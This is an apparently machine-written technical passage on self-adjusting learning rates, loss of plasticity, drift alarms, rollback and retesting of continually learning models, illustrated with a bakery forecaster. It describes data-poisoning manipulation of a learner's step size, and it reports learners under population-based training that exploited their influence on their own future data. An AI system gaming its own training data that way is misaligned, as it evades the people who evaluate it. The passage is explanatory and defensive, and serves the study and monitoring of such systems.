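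The benefit is genuine if the real data also repeat in a fixed order. The billion-weight model's average loss on the article it was about to train on was 1.03 when the articles came in a fixed order and 1.51 when they were shuffled.

### Loss can recover without behaviour

Recovery time also depends on which measure is used to judge recovery. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that lower loss on nearby text is weak evidence that a model can use what it learned during deployment. They gave three Qwen3 models a single weight update on a sentence containing an invented access code, then removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer fell in all three models, but none of them produced the code in any of 48 attempts.

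A stronger update made the smallest model give the right code 73% of the time when asked directly, but cut its pass rate on checks of unrelated behaviour from 98% to 10%. The weak update would have counted as learning in a test based on loss, and a test based only on recall would have missed the damage from the strong one.

Song and colleagues recommend comparing the updated model with one that received no update and with a system that stores the same sentence and looks it up. They also suggest comparing a model that is reset before each item with one that accumulates updates. If only the accumulating model does well, the improvement comes from general adaptation to the stream rather than from learning the latest item.

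In one of their tests, the access code later changed, which resembles a shift. In all 72 cases, the model gave neither the old code nor the new one after single weight updates. An explicit memory that replaced the old entry gave only the new code in 68 of the 72. But when the explicit memory also contained misleading paraphrases, a standard search never ranked the right sentence first in 48 attempts.

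These results come from a single update, which is a weak form of test-time training. They don't rule out that models trained specifically to learn from such updates could succeed, but those models would need the same tests.

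## How self-adjusting learners fail, and how it shows

Neural networks often adapt more slowly to new shifts after long training on changing data, because they lose plasticity. Adjusting the step size prevents only some forms of this loss, and the adjustment itself can also fail in other ways.

### When a network stops learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object from ImageNet, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 images. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in test accuracy would mean the network was learning less well.

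Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had declined at every step size to near or below that of a linear model. With some step sizes, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so the learner would have appeared to be improving in a short test.

This can also happen in an unchanging environment. In another of their tests, a simulated robot learned to walk on a surface with constant friction. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. As the robot's walk changes, so does the data it collects, which may be enough to cause the decline.

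Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the decline came later in larger models. According to their fitted curve, a model twice the size can take about 1.8 times as much training before the decline.

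On the same curve, the decline would start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Those are long extrapolations, and the measured effect was small enough for differences between languages to hide it. But the three smaller models that they also trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages declined too, so abrupt changes can't be the only cause.

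### Why a better step size may not be enough

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity. One was a growing number of dead units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so a gradient step of any size leaves them unchanged. On a series of 800 tasks with rearranged images of digits, up to 25% of the units died under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and about 60% died under Adam.

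A meta-gradient can't revive such a unit either. IDBD changes a weight's step size in proportion to the weight's input, and a dead unit outputs zero, so the step sizes of its outgoing weights never change.

The weights also grew, which can slow training. *SingularClip* (2026) describes a further slowdown in networks with normalisation layers, where multiplying some weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. If those weights double, their gradient halves, so an ordinary update changes them by only a quarter as much relative to their size. A step size four times as large would restore the original speed.

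Finally, the units' outputs became redundant. Effective rank measures this by counting the directions that contribute to a layer's output, with weak ones counting for less. Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction contributes 97% and the other three 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and the network starts the next task with very few distinct features.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that with each of these changes, the loss becomes almost flat in most directions before learning fails. If its curvature is 10 in the steepest direction and 0.0001 in a direction the new task needs, any step size above 0.2 makes the steep direction unstable. At 0.2, a thousand updates remove only 2% of the error in the flat direction.

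However, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, restored learning by changing only the step size. They start from a standard condition for an update to lower the loss on average:

step size < (2 / L) × G / (G + S / B)

L is the curvature along the update, G is the squared length of the true gradient, S is the noise variance of one example's gradient, and B is the number of examples per update. As the network fits a task, G shrinks, but S may not. If G falls to a ninth of S / B, the largest safe step is a tenth of what it would be without noise.

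In tests with Adam, growing weights raised the effective step size from task to task until it often exceeded this limit. The scheduler estimates a limit for each layer from the gradient noise and how erratically the curvature changes, and lowers the step size when it exceeds that limit. Across 40 tasks of memorising random labels, a network with a penalty on large weights kept improving with the scheduler but fell to chance accuracy without it.

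The network had only two layers, and the run was short compared with the thousands of tasks in Dohare and colleagues' tests. But it shows that some of what looks like permanent damage comes from steps that are too large. An engineer can't tell from weight growth alone whether to raise or lower the step size, because weight growth made updates too small in the normalised networks and too large in these.

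No other single measurement has proved reliable either. Baveja and colleagues compared two networks in which the number of curved directions stayed similarly high, yet one kept about 65% accuracy while the other fell to about 10%. This suggests that Prakash and colleagues' account is incomplete. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while plasticity worsened. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that effective rank ranked competing methods correctly on the ImageNet task, but that another common measure, the largest spectral norm of any layer, was less consistent.

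Measuring learning directly is therefore safer. An engineer can train copies of the network on a held-out task, each with a different step size, and then discard the copies. If one copy learns as well as a fresh network, the step size was the problem.

### Resets, clipping and decay

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least-used units. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no immediate effect on predictions. A grace period keeps it from being replaced right away. In one of their networks, the method replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates.

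That was enough to maintain plasticity for 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In a test that added classes of images five at a time, an ordinary network finished 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated this difference.

Other remedies keep the weights small. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) sets any weight that leaves a fixed range to the nearest limit. Clipping and last-layer decay both helped on the shuffled-label test described earlier. Ramesh and colleagues found that without either, plain gradient descent averaged only 26% accuracy on that test and Adam 12%. *FIRE* (2026) reinitialises weights so that each layer comes closer to preserving the lengths of its inputs, and proves that this is linked to smoother curvature, fewer dormant units and a higher effective rank.

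A remedy that works in one network may fail in another. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that a penalty on large weights kept an 11-million-weight image network learning almost perfectly but did not help a smaller one. Resetting inactive units helped on images but worked badly on text.

They also found that abrupt changes caused much of the damage. A small network that had to memorise new random labels for each task fell from 100% training accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. When the labels changed in 50 small stages, accuracy stayed near 100%. An engineer who controls the training data could mix old and new tasks in this way, but the bakery can't control how quickly the office fills up. Slow change isn't always safe, either. Dohare and colleagues saw errors rise in a problem where the inputs changed only one bit at a time.

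### Rates that are too high, too low or out of control

The remaining failures can affect even the bakery's single estimate, which has no units to lose.

**Chasing noise.** Suppose a noisy spell raises the step size to 0.5 and it stays there although demand is steady. The forecaster's average squared error is then 27% higher than it would be at 0.1, even though the forecaster looks responsive. Successive errors also tend to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.25. The surest check is to run a copy with a smaller step size on the same sales and compare the errors. Piray and Daw's simulations produced this failure in a learner that couldn't detect changes in noise. Baveja and colleagues' noisy updates are a version of it in neural networks.

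**Reacting late after a long calm.** A forecaster that treats demand as constant averages all past sales, so its step size after 100 days is 1/100 and still falling. If the office fills on day 101 and demand rises, the forecaster needs another 900 days to close nine tenths of the gap, and its errors keep the same sign for months. With a lower bound of 0.05 on the step size, it needs only 45 days. In calm periods, the bound typically leaves the forecast only 1.6 loaves away from average demand.

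A logged step size can look healthy while its effect shrinks. This happens when weights grow in a normalised network, and can also happen when a learner trains on stored experience, because each new record makes up a smaller share of the store. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) finds that gradients in reinforcement learning can weaken in proportion to 1/k, where k counts the stages of training, and compensates by weighting stored samples differently. Logging how far each update moves the weights or predictions, as well as the step size, is therefore worthwhile.

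**Runaway growth.** IDBD multiplies its step size by an exponential, so one bad record can make the step size explode. In the earlier worked example, the step size is 0.11 after the third day with the office full. Suppose that on the fourth day someone types 2,600 loaves instead of 260. The error has the same sign as the trace, so the step size jumps to about 2,450, and the next forecast is almost 6 million loaves.

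A badly chosen meta step size can produce the same result more slowly. The signs are a step size that keeps climbing and errors that grow with it. The joint limit on step sizes described earlier would stop the explosion, but the forecast would still jump to 2,600, so the errors need a limit too. After a runaway, the owner should restore the step sizes and traces along with the weights, because at a step size of 2,450 the next update would ruin the restored weights.

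### Quick gains and lost knowledge

An outer loop can also work as designed and still set a bad step size because its horizon is too short. This made the bakery's step size too large, but in neural networks it usually makes the step size too small. A smaller step immediately reduces the jitter that noise causes in steep directions, while progress in flat directions takes many updates to show. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and reports outer loops choosing step sizes orders of magnitude too small, even with a horizon of 100 steps.

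When the outer loop's horizon is too short, the loss it measures improves while the loss further ahead gets worse. To check for this, one can train copies of the learner from the same point with different step sizes and compare their losses after 1, 20 and 100 updates. If the ranking of the step sizes changes, the horizon is too short.

Fast adaptation can also destroy knowledge that the learner will need again. Suppose the bakery's model has learned that it sells 260 loaves when the office is full and that a hot day lowers sales by 20. The office empties during a heatwave, and sales are 180 instead of the expected 240. With a step size of 0.5 on both weights, the model lowers the base to 230 and changes the effect of heat to −50. Its forecast for another hot day is now right, but its forecast for the next cool day is 30 loaves too high if the office is still empty.

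Recent accuracy can't show this, so the owner needs to save data from some past cool days and test the model on it. A step size of 0.95 for the base and 0.05 for the heat effect would have limited the cool-day error to 3 loaves. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose deciding how much old knowledge to protect by using an explicit model of future tasks to choose what to train on. In a simple case with controlled drift, they show that training on a window of recent tasks can beat both keeping everything and starting afresh. They add that full retention is still the right standard when memory matters for reasons other than current performance.

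### Misleading surprises

So far the data have been honest. But anyone who can influence the data can also influence a step size that depends on it.

Suppose demand is steady at 200 loaves and a rival buys 60 extra every second day. Sales alternate between 260 and 200, so the errors keep switching sign and IDBD shortens its steps. With the settings of the worked example, the step size falls from 0.1 to about 0.03 in 100 days. When demand really changes, the forecaster at first adapts about a quarter as fast as it would have before. The rival could instead make IDBD lengthen its steps by buying the extra loaves for a week and then stopping. The change-point rule is easier to fool, as the wedding order showed.

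These are calculations, and the rival has to buy 3,000 loaves. Experiments have shown that poisoned data can corrupt an online learner's predictions. Wang and Chaudhuri studied such attacks on online classifiers in 2018, in which an attacker could alter a small share of the stream. Kloft and Laskov proved in 2012 that an attacker with full control of the traffic can move an online anomaly detector towards accepting an attack, but that the possible damage is strictly limited if the attacker controls a small enough share of the data. Neither study covered attacks on an outer loop that sets a learning rate. It seems very likely that an attacker could corrupt that loop too, because it learns from the same stream.

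Ignoring all surprising data is a poor defence, since real shifts are surprising too. Kloft and Laskov's result suggests limiting how much any one source can contribute. The bakery could cap how many loaves one customer can add to the sales record. The outer loop could also use a separate set of trusted data, as long as that set is updated to reflect real changes.

### Learners that change their own data

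Suppose the bakery bakes exactly as many loaves as the program forecasts. It can't sell more than it bakes, so recorded sales never exceed the forecast and the error is never positive. With demand averaging 200 and a forecast of 200, the error averages about −4 on the first day, and the forecast can only fall after that. If the office fills and 260 people want bread, the log shows a sold-out day and an error of zero. Errors closer to zero therefore mean that more customers went home without bread.

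The analysis of continual learning by Lanzillotta and colleagues assumes that in supervised learning, the next observation doesn't depend on the learner's output. That is no longer true at the bakery. The owner could make it true again by baking 280 loaves on randomly chosen days and updating the forecast only from those days.

An outer loop can make the problem worse by favouring settings or weights that lead to easier data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in 2020 with learners that repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but reduced the reward on the next move by a full point. The inner loop gave no weight to future rewards and learned to defect, as its designers would expect.

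The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly perturbs their learning rates. Many learners now cooperated, giving up immediate reward for a better situation on the next move. The outer loop ranked learners only by their latest reward, but those with a good latest reward had usually cooperated on the previous move. The outer loop had the same effect in a second test, where a worse current prediction made the next target easier to predict.

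Because this outer loop copied weights as well as adjusting learning rates, the result doesn't show that adjusting learning rates alone would produce the same behavior. The researchers also built the incentive for that behavior into the games. The claim that a deployed recommender would drive away users it predicts poorly is plausible, but it rests on analogy. To counter the behavior, the researchers kept moving learners between environments so that no learner inherited the conditions it had created. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

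A longer horizon corrects an outer loop's short-sightedness by making it better at valuing slow progress, but it also makes the loop better at exploiting its influence on future data. In a further version of the game, an outer loop that added up rewards over 10 or 100 moves led to more cooperation than one that counted a single move.

### Telling the failures apart

Several of these failures leave similar traces in a log, so the table gives a check for each.

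| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks take longer or end worse, at every step size | Loss of plasticity | Train copies on a held-out task at several step sizes, and compare them with a fresh network | Replace little-used units; decay or clip weights |
| High step size, errors that switch sign, no gain in accuracy | Chasing noise | Run a slower copy on the same data | Lower the step size; estimate noise separately from drift |
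| Low step size, errors that keep one sign after a change | Late reaction after a calm period | Raise the step size on a copy | Set a lower bound; raise the step size when a change is likely |
| Climbing step size, growing errors | Runaway growth | Look for one extreme record; add up step size × input² | Limit errors and step sizes; restore weights, step sizes and traces together |
| Next loss improves, later losses worsen | Horizon too short | Compare copies after 1, 20 and 100 updates | Lengthen the horizon |
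| Good on recent data, poor on returning conditions | Overwriting | Test on stored examples from old conditions | Use separate step sizes; rehearse or store old solutions |
| Step size moves with data from a few sources | Manipulation | Recalculate it without each source | Limit each source's influence; use trusted data in the outer loop |
| Small errors, worsening results outside the log | The learner's outputs shape its data | Ignore its output on randomly chosen occasions | Keep doing so, and learn from those occasions |

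## Monitoring a deployed system that changes its own speed

The checks in the table above only help if someone suspects a failure and runs them. Once the bakery's forecaster runs unattended, the owner needs an alarm. Standard drift alarms work poorly here because they are designed to monitor the errors of a model that doesn't change.

### How adaptation hides a shift

Most drift alarms are based on a model's errors, according to the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022). *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a system that forecasts the workload of cloud computers, has a typical alarm that fires when the average recent error exceeds a set multiple of the average error on validation data. An earlier version set the limit several standard deviations above the mean. Individual errors varied so much that this limit was too high for the alarm to fire in any of four scenarios.

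Other alarms add up errors. Suppose the bakery's alarm adds up the part of each day's error above 10 loaves and fires when the total reaches 200. The office fills, and sales go from 200 to 260 loaves a day. Without noise, a forecast fixed at 200 adds 50 a day to the total, so the alarm fires on day 4. If the forecaster adapts with a step size of 0.1, the alarm fires on day 6. With a step size of 0.5, the first four errors are 60, 30, 15 and 7.5, so the total stops at 75 and the alarm never fires.

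The alarm's silence is harmless if the new sales are real and the owner cares only about the forecast. But the alarm would also stay silent if the forecaster had quickly learned from false data.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in adaptive random forests, groups of decision trees that keep learning and replace trees whose errors change. Across 1,080 simulated shifts in financial series, a cumulative alarm on the forest's errors detected none, while the same alarm on a single tree with no drift handling detected 932.

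Larger shifts can be harder to detect than smaller ones. In another simulation, a cumulative alarm detected 92% of shifts that immediately raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50. The forest recovered so fast from the larger shifts that less evidence built up. Nearly all of this recovery came from routine updates to existing trees, so preventing the forest from replacing trees only partly restored detection.

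ADWIN, a common alarm that compares older and newer errors within a window, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts in the same forest. But *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (2025) points out that ADWIN also fires when errors fall. Successful learning can therefore trigger a false alarm. Minato and colleagues did not test neural networks.

The opposite problem also occurred on noisier data. In one real data stream with a single gradual change, a cumulative alarm fired 86 times for the forest and 7 times for the single tree. The forest kept replacing trees unnecessarily, and the new trees made mistakes until they had learned enough.

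### Keeping a frozen copy

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied a system closer to the bakery's. A Kalman filter corrected the forecasts of a frozen neural network, and a meta-gradient adjusted how quickly the filter discounted old data. An alarm monitored the errors that the filter learned from. The alarm was based on a statistical test that should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, but it fired in all 135 runs on untampered data.

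The test's guarantee fails when successive errors are too closely related. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two successive forecasts shared 95 of them. In a simulation that changed only this overlap, the number of runs with false alarms rose from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The bakery would have the same problem if it made a new forecast every day of the next month's sales.

Han and colleagues then added a sustained change to the data and ran another alarm on the errors of the frozen network and of the adapting system. Within 960 steps, the alarm fired in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen network's errors and in none on the adapting system's. It did not fire in any of the matching runs without a change. The adapting system had adjusted to the change, but the frozen network's errors stayed high.

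A deployed learner should therefore run alongside a frozen copy of itself that receives the same inputs. Comparing their errors helps to separate a hidden shift from harmful adaptation:

| Frozen copy's errors | Adapting model's errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No shift that affects the forecasts |
| Changed | Low | The model has absorbed a shift |
| Changed | High | The model is not keeping up with a shift |
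| Steady | Rising | Adaptation is making the model worse |

The owner should watch for both rises and falls in the frozen copy's error. If the copy is frozen at 200 loaves, its error rises to 60 when the office fills and falls back to about zero when the office empties. At that point the adapting forecaster suddenly predicts 60 loaves too many.

A frozen copy can't show the owner whether new data are genuine, and it becomes less informative as it ages. Replacing it with each approved version of the model keeps it informative, as long as someone has checked that version first. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that track physical systems, warns that repeatedly resetting an alarm's limits can delay detection or tie the alarm to an outdated reference. It adds that a detected change doesn't by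 itself show that a model has become inadequate.

### What to record

An alarm is only useful if the records let someone work out what happened. For a learner that changes its own speed, they should include:

- **Step sizes or gate values.** With one step size per weight, the largest values and the overall spread are usually enough. A recurrent network may have no single number to log, but an engineer can give a copy of it a forecast error of known size and measure what fraction of that error it corrects.
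- **The size of each update**, both in the weights and in the predictions. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that errors can respond late to gradual drift, and monitors the gradient with respect to the model's parameters instead.
- **Recovery time after each shift**, together with the size of the shift. The frozen copy's errors help to date its start.
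- **Accuracy on a fixed reference set** that the model never trains on, including examples of conditions that may return.
- **The version of the weights or memory behind each prediction.** A version should include the step sizes and traces, and for a language-model agent its stored notes.

The frozen copy can't replace the reference set, because a model that has overwritten old knowledge may still beat the copy on current data.

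### Testing the running error

With enough labelled data, an alarm can test directly whether an adapting model has become worse than its owner allows. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended such a test to classifiers that keep changing after deployment. It compares the source risk, which is the original model's expected error rate on the kind of data it was built for, with the running risk, which is the average expected error rate since deployment, using the version of the model active at each step.

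The procedure with labels has four steps:

1. Measure the original model's error on labelled calibration data and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper bound on the source risk.
2. After each batch of new data, average the errors since deployment and subtract another margin. This gives a lower bound on the running risk.
3. Add a tolerance to the upper bound to set the alarm limit.
4. Raise the alarm if the lower bound exceeds this limit.

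Suppose a classifier gets 20% of its calibration examples wrong. With 1,000 examples and Schirmer and colleagues' settings, their formula adds a margin of about 6 percentage points, so the upper bound is 26%. A tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm limit at 31%. If the running error is 40% with a margin of 10 points, the lower bound is 30% and the alarm does not fire. If the running error stays at 40% while more data reduce the margin to 8 points, the lower bound rises to 32% and the alarm fires.

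In step 2, Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, whose bounds hold simultaneously at all times with a chosen probability. An ordinary confidence interval would not work, because it would be checked after every batch and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With their settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model adapts, but it requires independent data and a loss with a known maximum. It therefore doesn't cover the bakery's daily errors, which are neither independent nor limited in size.

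**Without labels**, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the class it ranks most likely. The monitor takes the share of new predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and subtracts the share of calibration examples on which the original model was uncertain but right. If 45% of new predictions are uncertain and 8% of calibration examples were uncertain but right, the estimated error rate is at least 37%. The monitor then applies a confidence sequence as before.

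Some adaptation methods train a model to be more confident, which would make a fixed threshold useless. So after every update, the monitor runs the model on the calibration data and chooses the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This adds computation, though in most tests 100 calibration examples worked almost as well as 1,000.

The label-free version also assumes that, on average, any increase in uncertain but correct predictions over the calibration data is offset by at least as many confident mistakes. Otherwise the estimated minimum can exceed the real error rate and cause a false alarm. Confident mistakes make the estimate too low, which leaves it valid as a minimum but means the alarm may come late or never. Checking the assumption in deployment requires labels.

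Schirmer and colleagues checked it in experiments where they had labels, using four adaptation methods. On images with severe artificial noise, the alarm fired in fewer than 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected the drop in accuracy on newer school portraits. It did not fire on unshifted images or on satellite images, where the error rose but remained below the limit. The assumption held at most steps for the adapting models, with slight violations early in some streams.

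In the test closest to a runaway step size, one method ran with a learning rate of 0.1, which was far too high. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the alarm fired shortly afterwards. But for two methods that change only a network's last layer, uncertainty predicted error poorly, and the alarm failed under severe shift. Measuring the distance from each image to the nearest class's typical representation worked better. None of the tests involved a model that adjusted its own learning rate.

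The short detection delays also depend on when the shift comes. In the severe-noise test, the shift was present from the beginning, so no earlier successes lowered the running average. Suppose the classifier in the example runs for 1,000 batches with a 20% error rate, which then jumps to 50%. Even with no margin for sampling error, the running average would need about 580 more batches to pass 31%. If the jump came after only 100 batches, it would need about 58. The owner could restart the average every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

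### Adjustment speed as a safety limit

All these alarms react to errors that have already happened. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes restricting a system's actions before a shift if the system probably can't adapt in time. The decision depends on an adaptation-feasibility ratio:

ratio = size of the forecast shift / size of shift from which the learner can recover

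The denominator comes from training records. Tomashevskiy takes the shifts after which the rate of unsafe events stayed below a chosen level over a fixed recovery period, and uses a high quantile of their sizes. This is close to the largest shift from which the learner has recovered, but less sensitive to one lucky case. If the ratio exceeds 1, the system lowers the predicted risk it will accept from any action:

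risk limit = normal limit − strictness × (ratio − 1)

For the bakery, suppose recovery means getting within 10 loaves of true demand after 7 updates. With a step size of 0.3, about 8% of the initial gap remains after 7 updates, so the forecaster can recover from a shift of up to 121 loaves. When the office announces that its staff are returning, the owner expects demand to rise by 60 loaves. The ratio of the expected shift to the largest recoverable shift is about 0.5, so the owner makes no changes to the forecaster.

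With a step size of 0.1, 48% of the gap remains after 7 updates, so the forecaster can recover only from shifts of up to 21 loaves. The ratio for the same announcement is 2.9. Suppose the program may normally place any flour order with at most a 20% risk of running out, and the strictness is 5 percentage points. The limit falls to about 10.5%, so the program can no longer place an order with a 15% risk. It has to choose a safer order or, if there is none, use a fallback such as asking the owner.

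A self-adjusting learner can make its recovery limit out of date by changing its step size. If the forecaster in the example lowers its step size from 0.3 to 0.1 during a calm spell, the limit of 121 loaves from the old records is almost six times too high. The owner has to recalculate the limit whenever the step size changes much. Tomashevskiy calibrates the limit on training runs and describes it as a practical threshold, not a full measure of the ability to learn.

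Another weakness of the quantile is that it includes only successful recoveries. A learner that recovered from 5 shifts of 60 loaves and failed to recover from 50 others of the same size could still have a limit of 60. It would be safer to estimate the chance of recovery at each size, counting the failures too.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed, aggressiveness and observation noise changed. The car's controller trained for 20,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds. One version penalised risky actions during training when the ratio exceeded 1. A second version blocked actions above the risk limit. The full method did both. The table shows the percentage of steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or too small a gap, with 95% confidence margins.

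| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Blocking only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The full method had the fewest violations in the first column, but its margin of error overlaps with that of blocking alone, which did better in the other two columns. The columns are also a poor measure of recovery, because traffic conditions changed every two steps on average, so the "first 1,000 steps after a switch" contain about 500 more switches. With random changes this frequent, even a good forecaster could probably predict little more than average conditions ten updates ahead.

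Two rows also conflict with the definitions. For the penalty and for blocking alone, the violation rate in the worst 1,000-step window is lower than the average across such windows, which is impossible. Either the calculations differ from their description or some figures are wrong.

Even if the figures were correct, the test wouldn't show that the ratio is useful. The blocking version screens actions at the normal limit when the ratio is below 1, and the test didn't compare it with a version that always used a fixed limit. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully analyze how well the car did its task, so some of the improvement may come from excessive caution. The controller's learning rate was fixed throughout. The ratio is sensible to log, but this experiment is weak grounds for using it to control a real system.

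### Is the learned step size a useful alarm?

The learner already computes its own step size, so monitoring it requires nothing extra, and it sometimes reveals a fault. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019) applied TIDBD, the temporal-difference version of IDBD, to signals from a robot arm. When the experimenters simulated stuck sensors, the largest step size rose from 0.00255 to about 0.005. But step sizes also rose for predictions about other sensors, so the rise indicated a fault but not its location. When four sensors were broken instead of stuck, their own step sizes fell, so an alarm that responded only to rises would have missed the fault.

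A step size tuned by meta-gradient usually changes too slowly to signal a single shift. In the worked IDBD example, it had barely risen after three days with the office full. It is more useful for detecting that conditions have become more changeable over weeks or months. The change-point rule reacts within a day, but it also reacts to a one-off wedding order.

A rise in the learning rate can have several causes, and the frozen copy helps distinguish them. If demand has really jumped, the frozen copy's errors have a new average and keep the same sign. If only the noise has increased, they scatter more widely around the old average. Manipulated data can imitate either pattern, so the earlier check on each data source is still needed. If the frozen copy's errors haven't changed, the fault is probably in the outer loop.

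A system can be unsafe even when its step size is stable, because the step size may have been wrong for months or the system may be learning from false data at its usual speed. The step size is therefore most useful for deciding when to examine the system's other records.

### Caps, freezes, rollbacks and people

**Capping the step size** limits the damage while learning continues. With a cap of 0.3, a wedding order for 60 extra loaves moves the forecast by at most 18. When the change is real, the forecast takes longer to catch up because it can no longer move most of the way in a single day.

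Han and colleagues' experiments show why the response to an alarm needs a cap as well. In their original design, an alarm reset the Kalman filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, which raised the filter's step size, and also made it forget faster. When labels arrived immediately, errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. When they removed the reset and capped the remaining changes, this happened in only 1. The capped version still lost accuracy when false labels persisted, because a cap only slows learning from bad data.

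**Freezing learning** stops further damage from bad data, but the forecast stays wrong if the shift is real. If the office fills during a freeze, the bakery is 60 loaves short every day until someone lifts the freeze. In Minato and colleagues' tests, the alarm could detect shifts again when the forest had no drift handling, but after the most severe shift that forest's accuracy was about 24 percentage points below the adaptive forest's.

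Freezing can also improve performance. When Han and colleagues delayed the labels to match when a real forecasting system would receive them, the frozen network beat the adapting system in 29 of 30 comparisons. An owner should find out before deployment whether adaptation helps with the labels that will be available, because if it doesn't, freezing won't hurt performance.

**Rolling back** restores an earlier version and is the only one of these responses that removes damage already in the weights. It also removes everything useful the model has learned since. If the owner mistakes a real rise in demand for a fault and restores the forecast of 200, the forecaster has to learn the new level again. Many adaptive models reset themselves wholly or partly whenever a drift alarm fires, as *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes, so false alarms can repeatedly erase good learning.

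*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes reducing this loss by choosing when to reset and which layers to reset, starting with those nearest the output. The method also helps the network recover reset weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A simpler precaution is to save versions often, so that a rollback loses days of learning instead of months. The owner should also keep the data from the discarded period, since a corrected learner can retrain on the genuine part.

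**Calling a person** makes sense when the records alone can't show whether a change is real or the data is false. The owner can phone the office and ask whether it has filled up. But people take time to respond, and they start to ignore alarms after frequent false ones. The system in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends retraining only when three detectors agree. Its alarm came about 10 minutes after a software update changed a parking service's behaviour.

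Many systems can't stop while they wait for an answer, as noted in the review of digital twins, and the bakery still has to bake tomorrow morning. A reasonable default is to cap the step size as soon as an alarm fires and let an uncapped copy keep learning without controlling any orders. If the owner confirms that the office has filled, the uncapped copy can take over with no learning lost. If the sales were false, the owner can discard that copy and roll the capped forecaster back to the last version that passed on the reference set.

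## How long a safety test stays valid when the system keeps learning

A safety test describes a system at the time of the test. The bakery's forecaster changes its estimate every evening, so a test from March describes a different version from the one running in June.

How soon a safety test goes out of date depends on how fast the system learns. Suppose each update replaces a share α of the old behaviour, as the bakery's rule replaces a share α of the old estimate. After n updates, a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the tested behaviour is left. The table includes α = 0.095 and α = 0.618, the best step sizes for slow and fast drift in the earlier example.

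| Step size α | Left after 1 update | Left after 7 updates | Updates until about half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 93% | 69 |
| 0.095 | 90.5% | 50% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8% | 2 |
| 0.618 | 38% | 0.1% | 1 |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any real system.

When a learner sets its own step size α, a safety test doesn't stay valid for a fixed time. Three updates at α = 0.095 leave 74% of the tested behaviour. If a shift then raises α to 0.618, one more update leaves 28%. The owner could multiply together the logged values of 1 − α and retest when the product falls below, say, 0.5, instead of retesting once a month.

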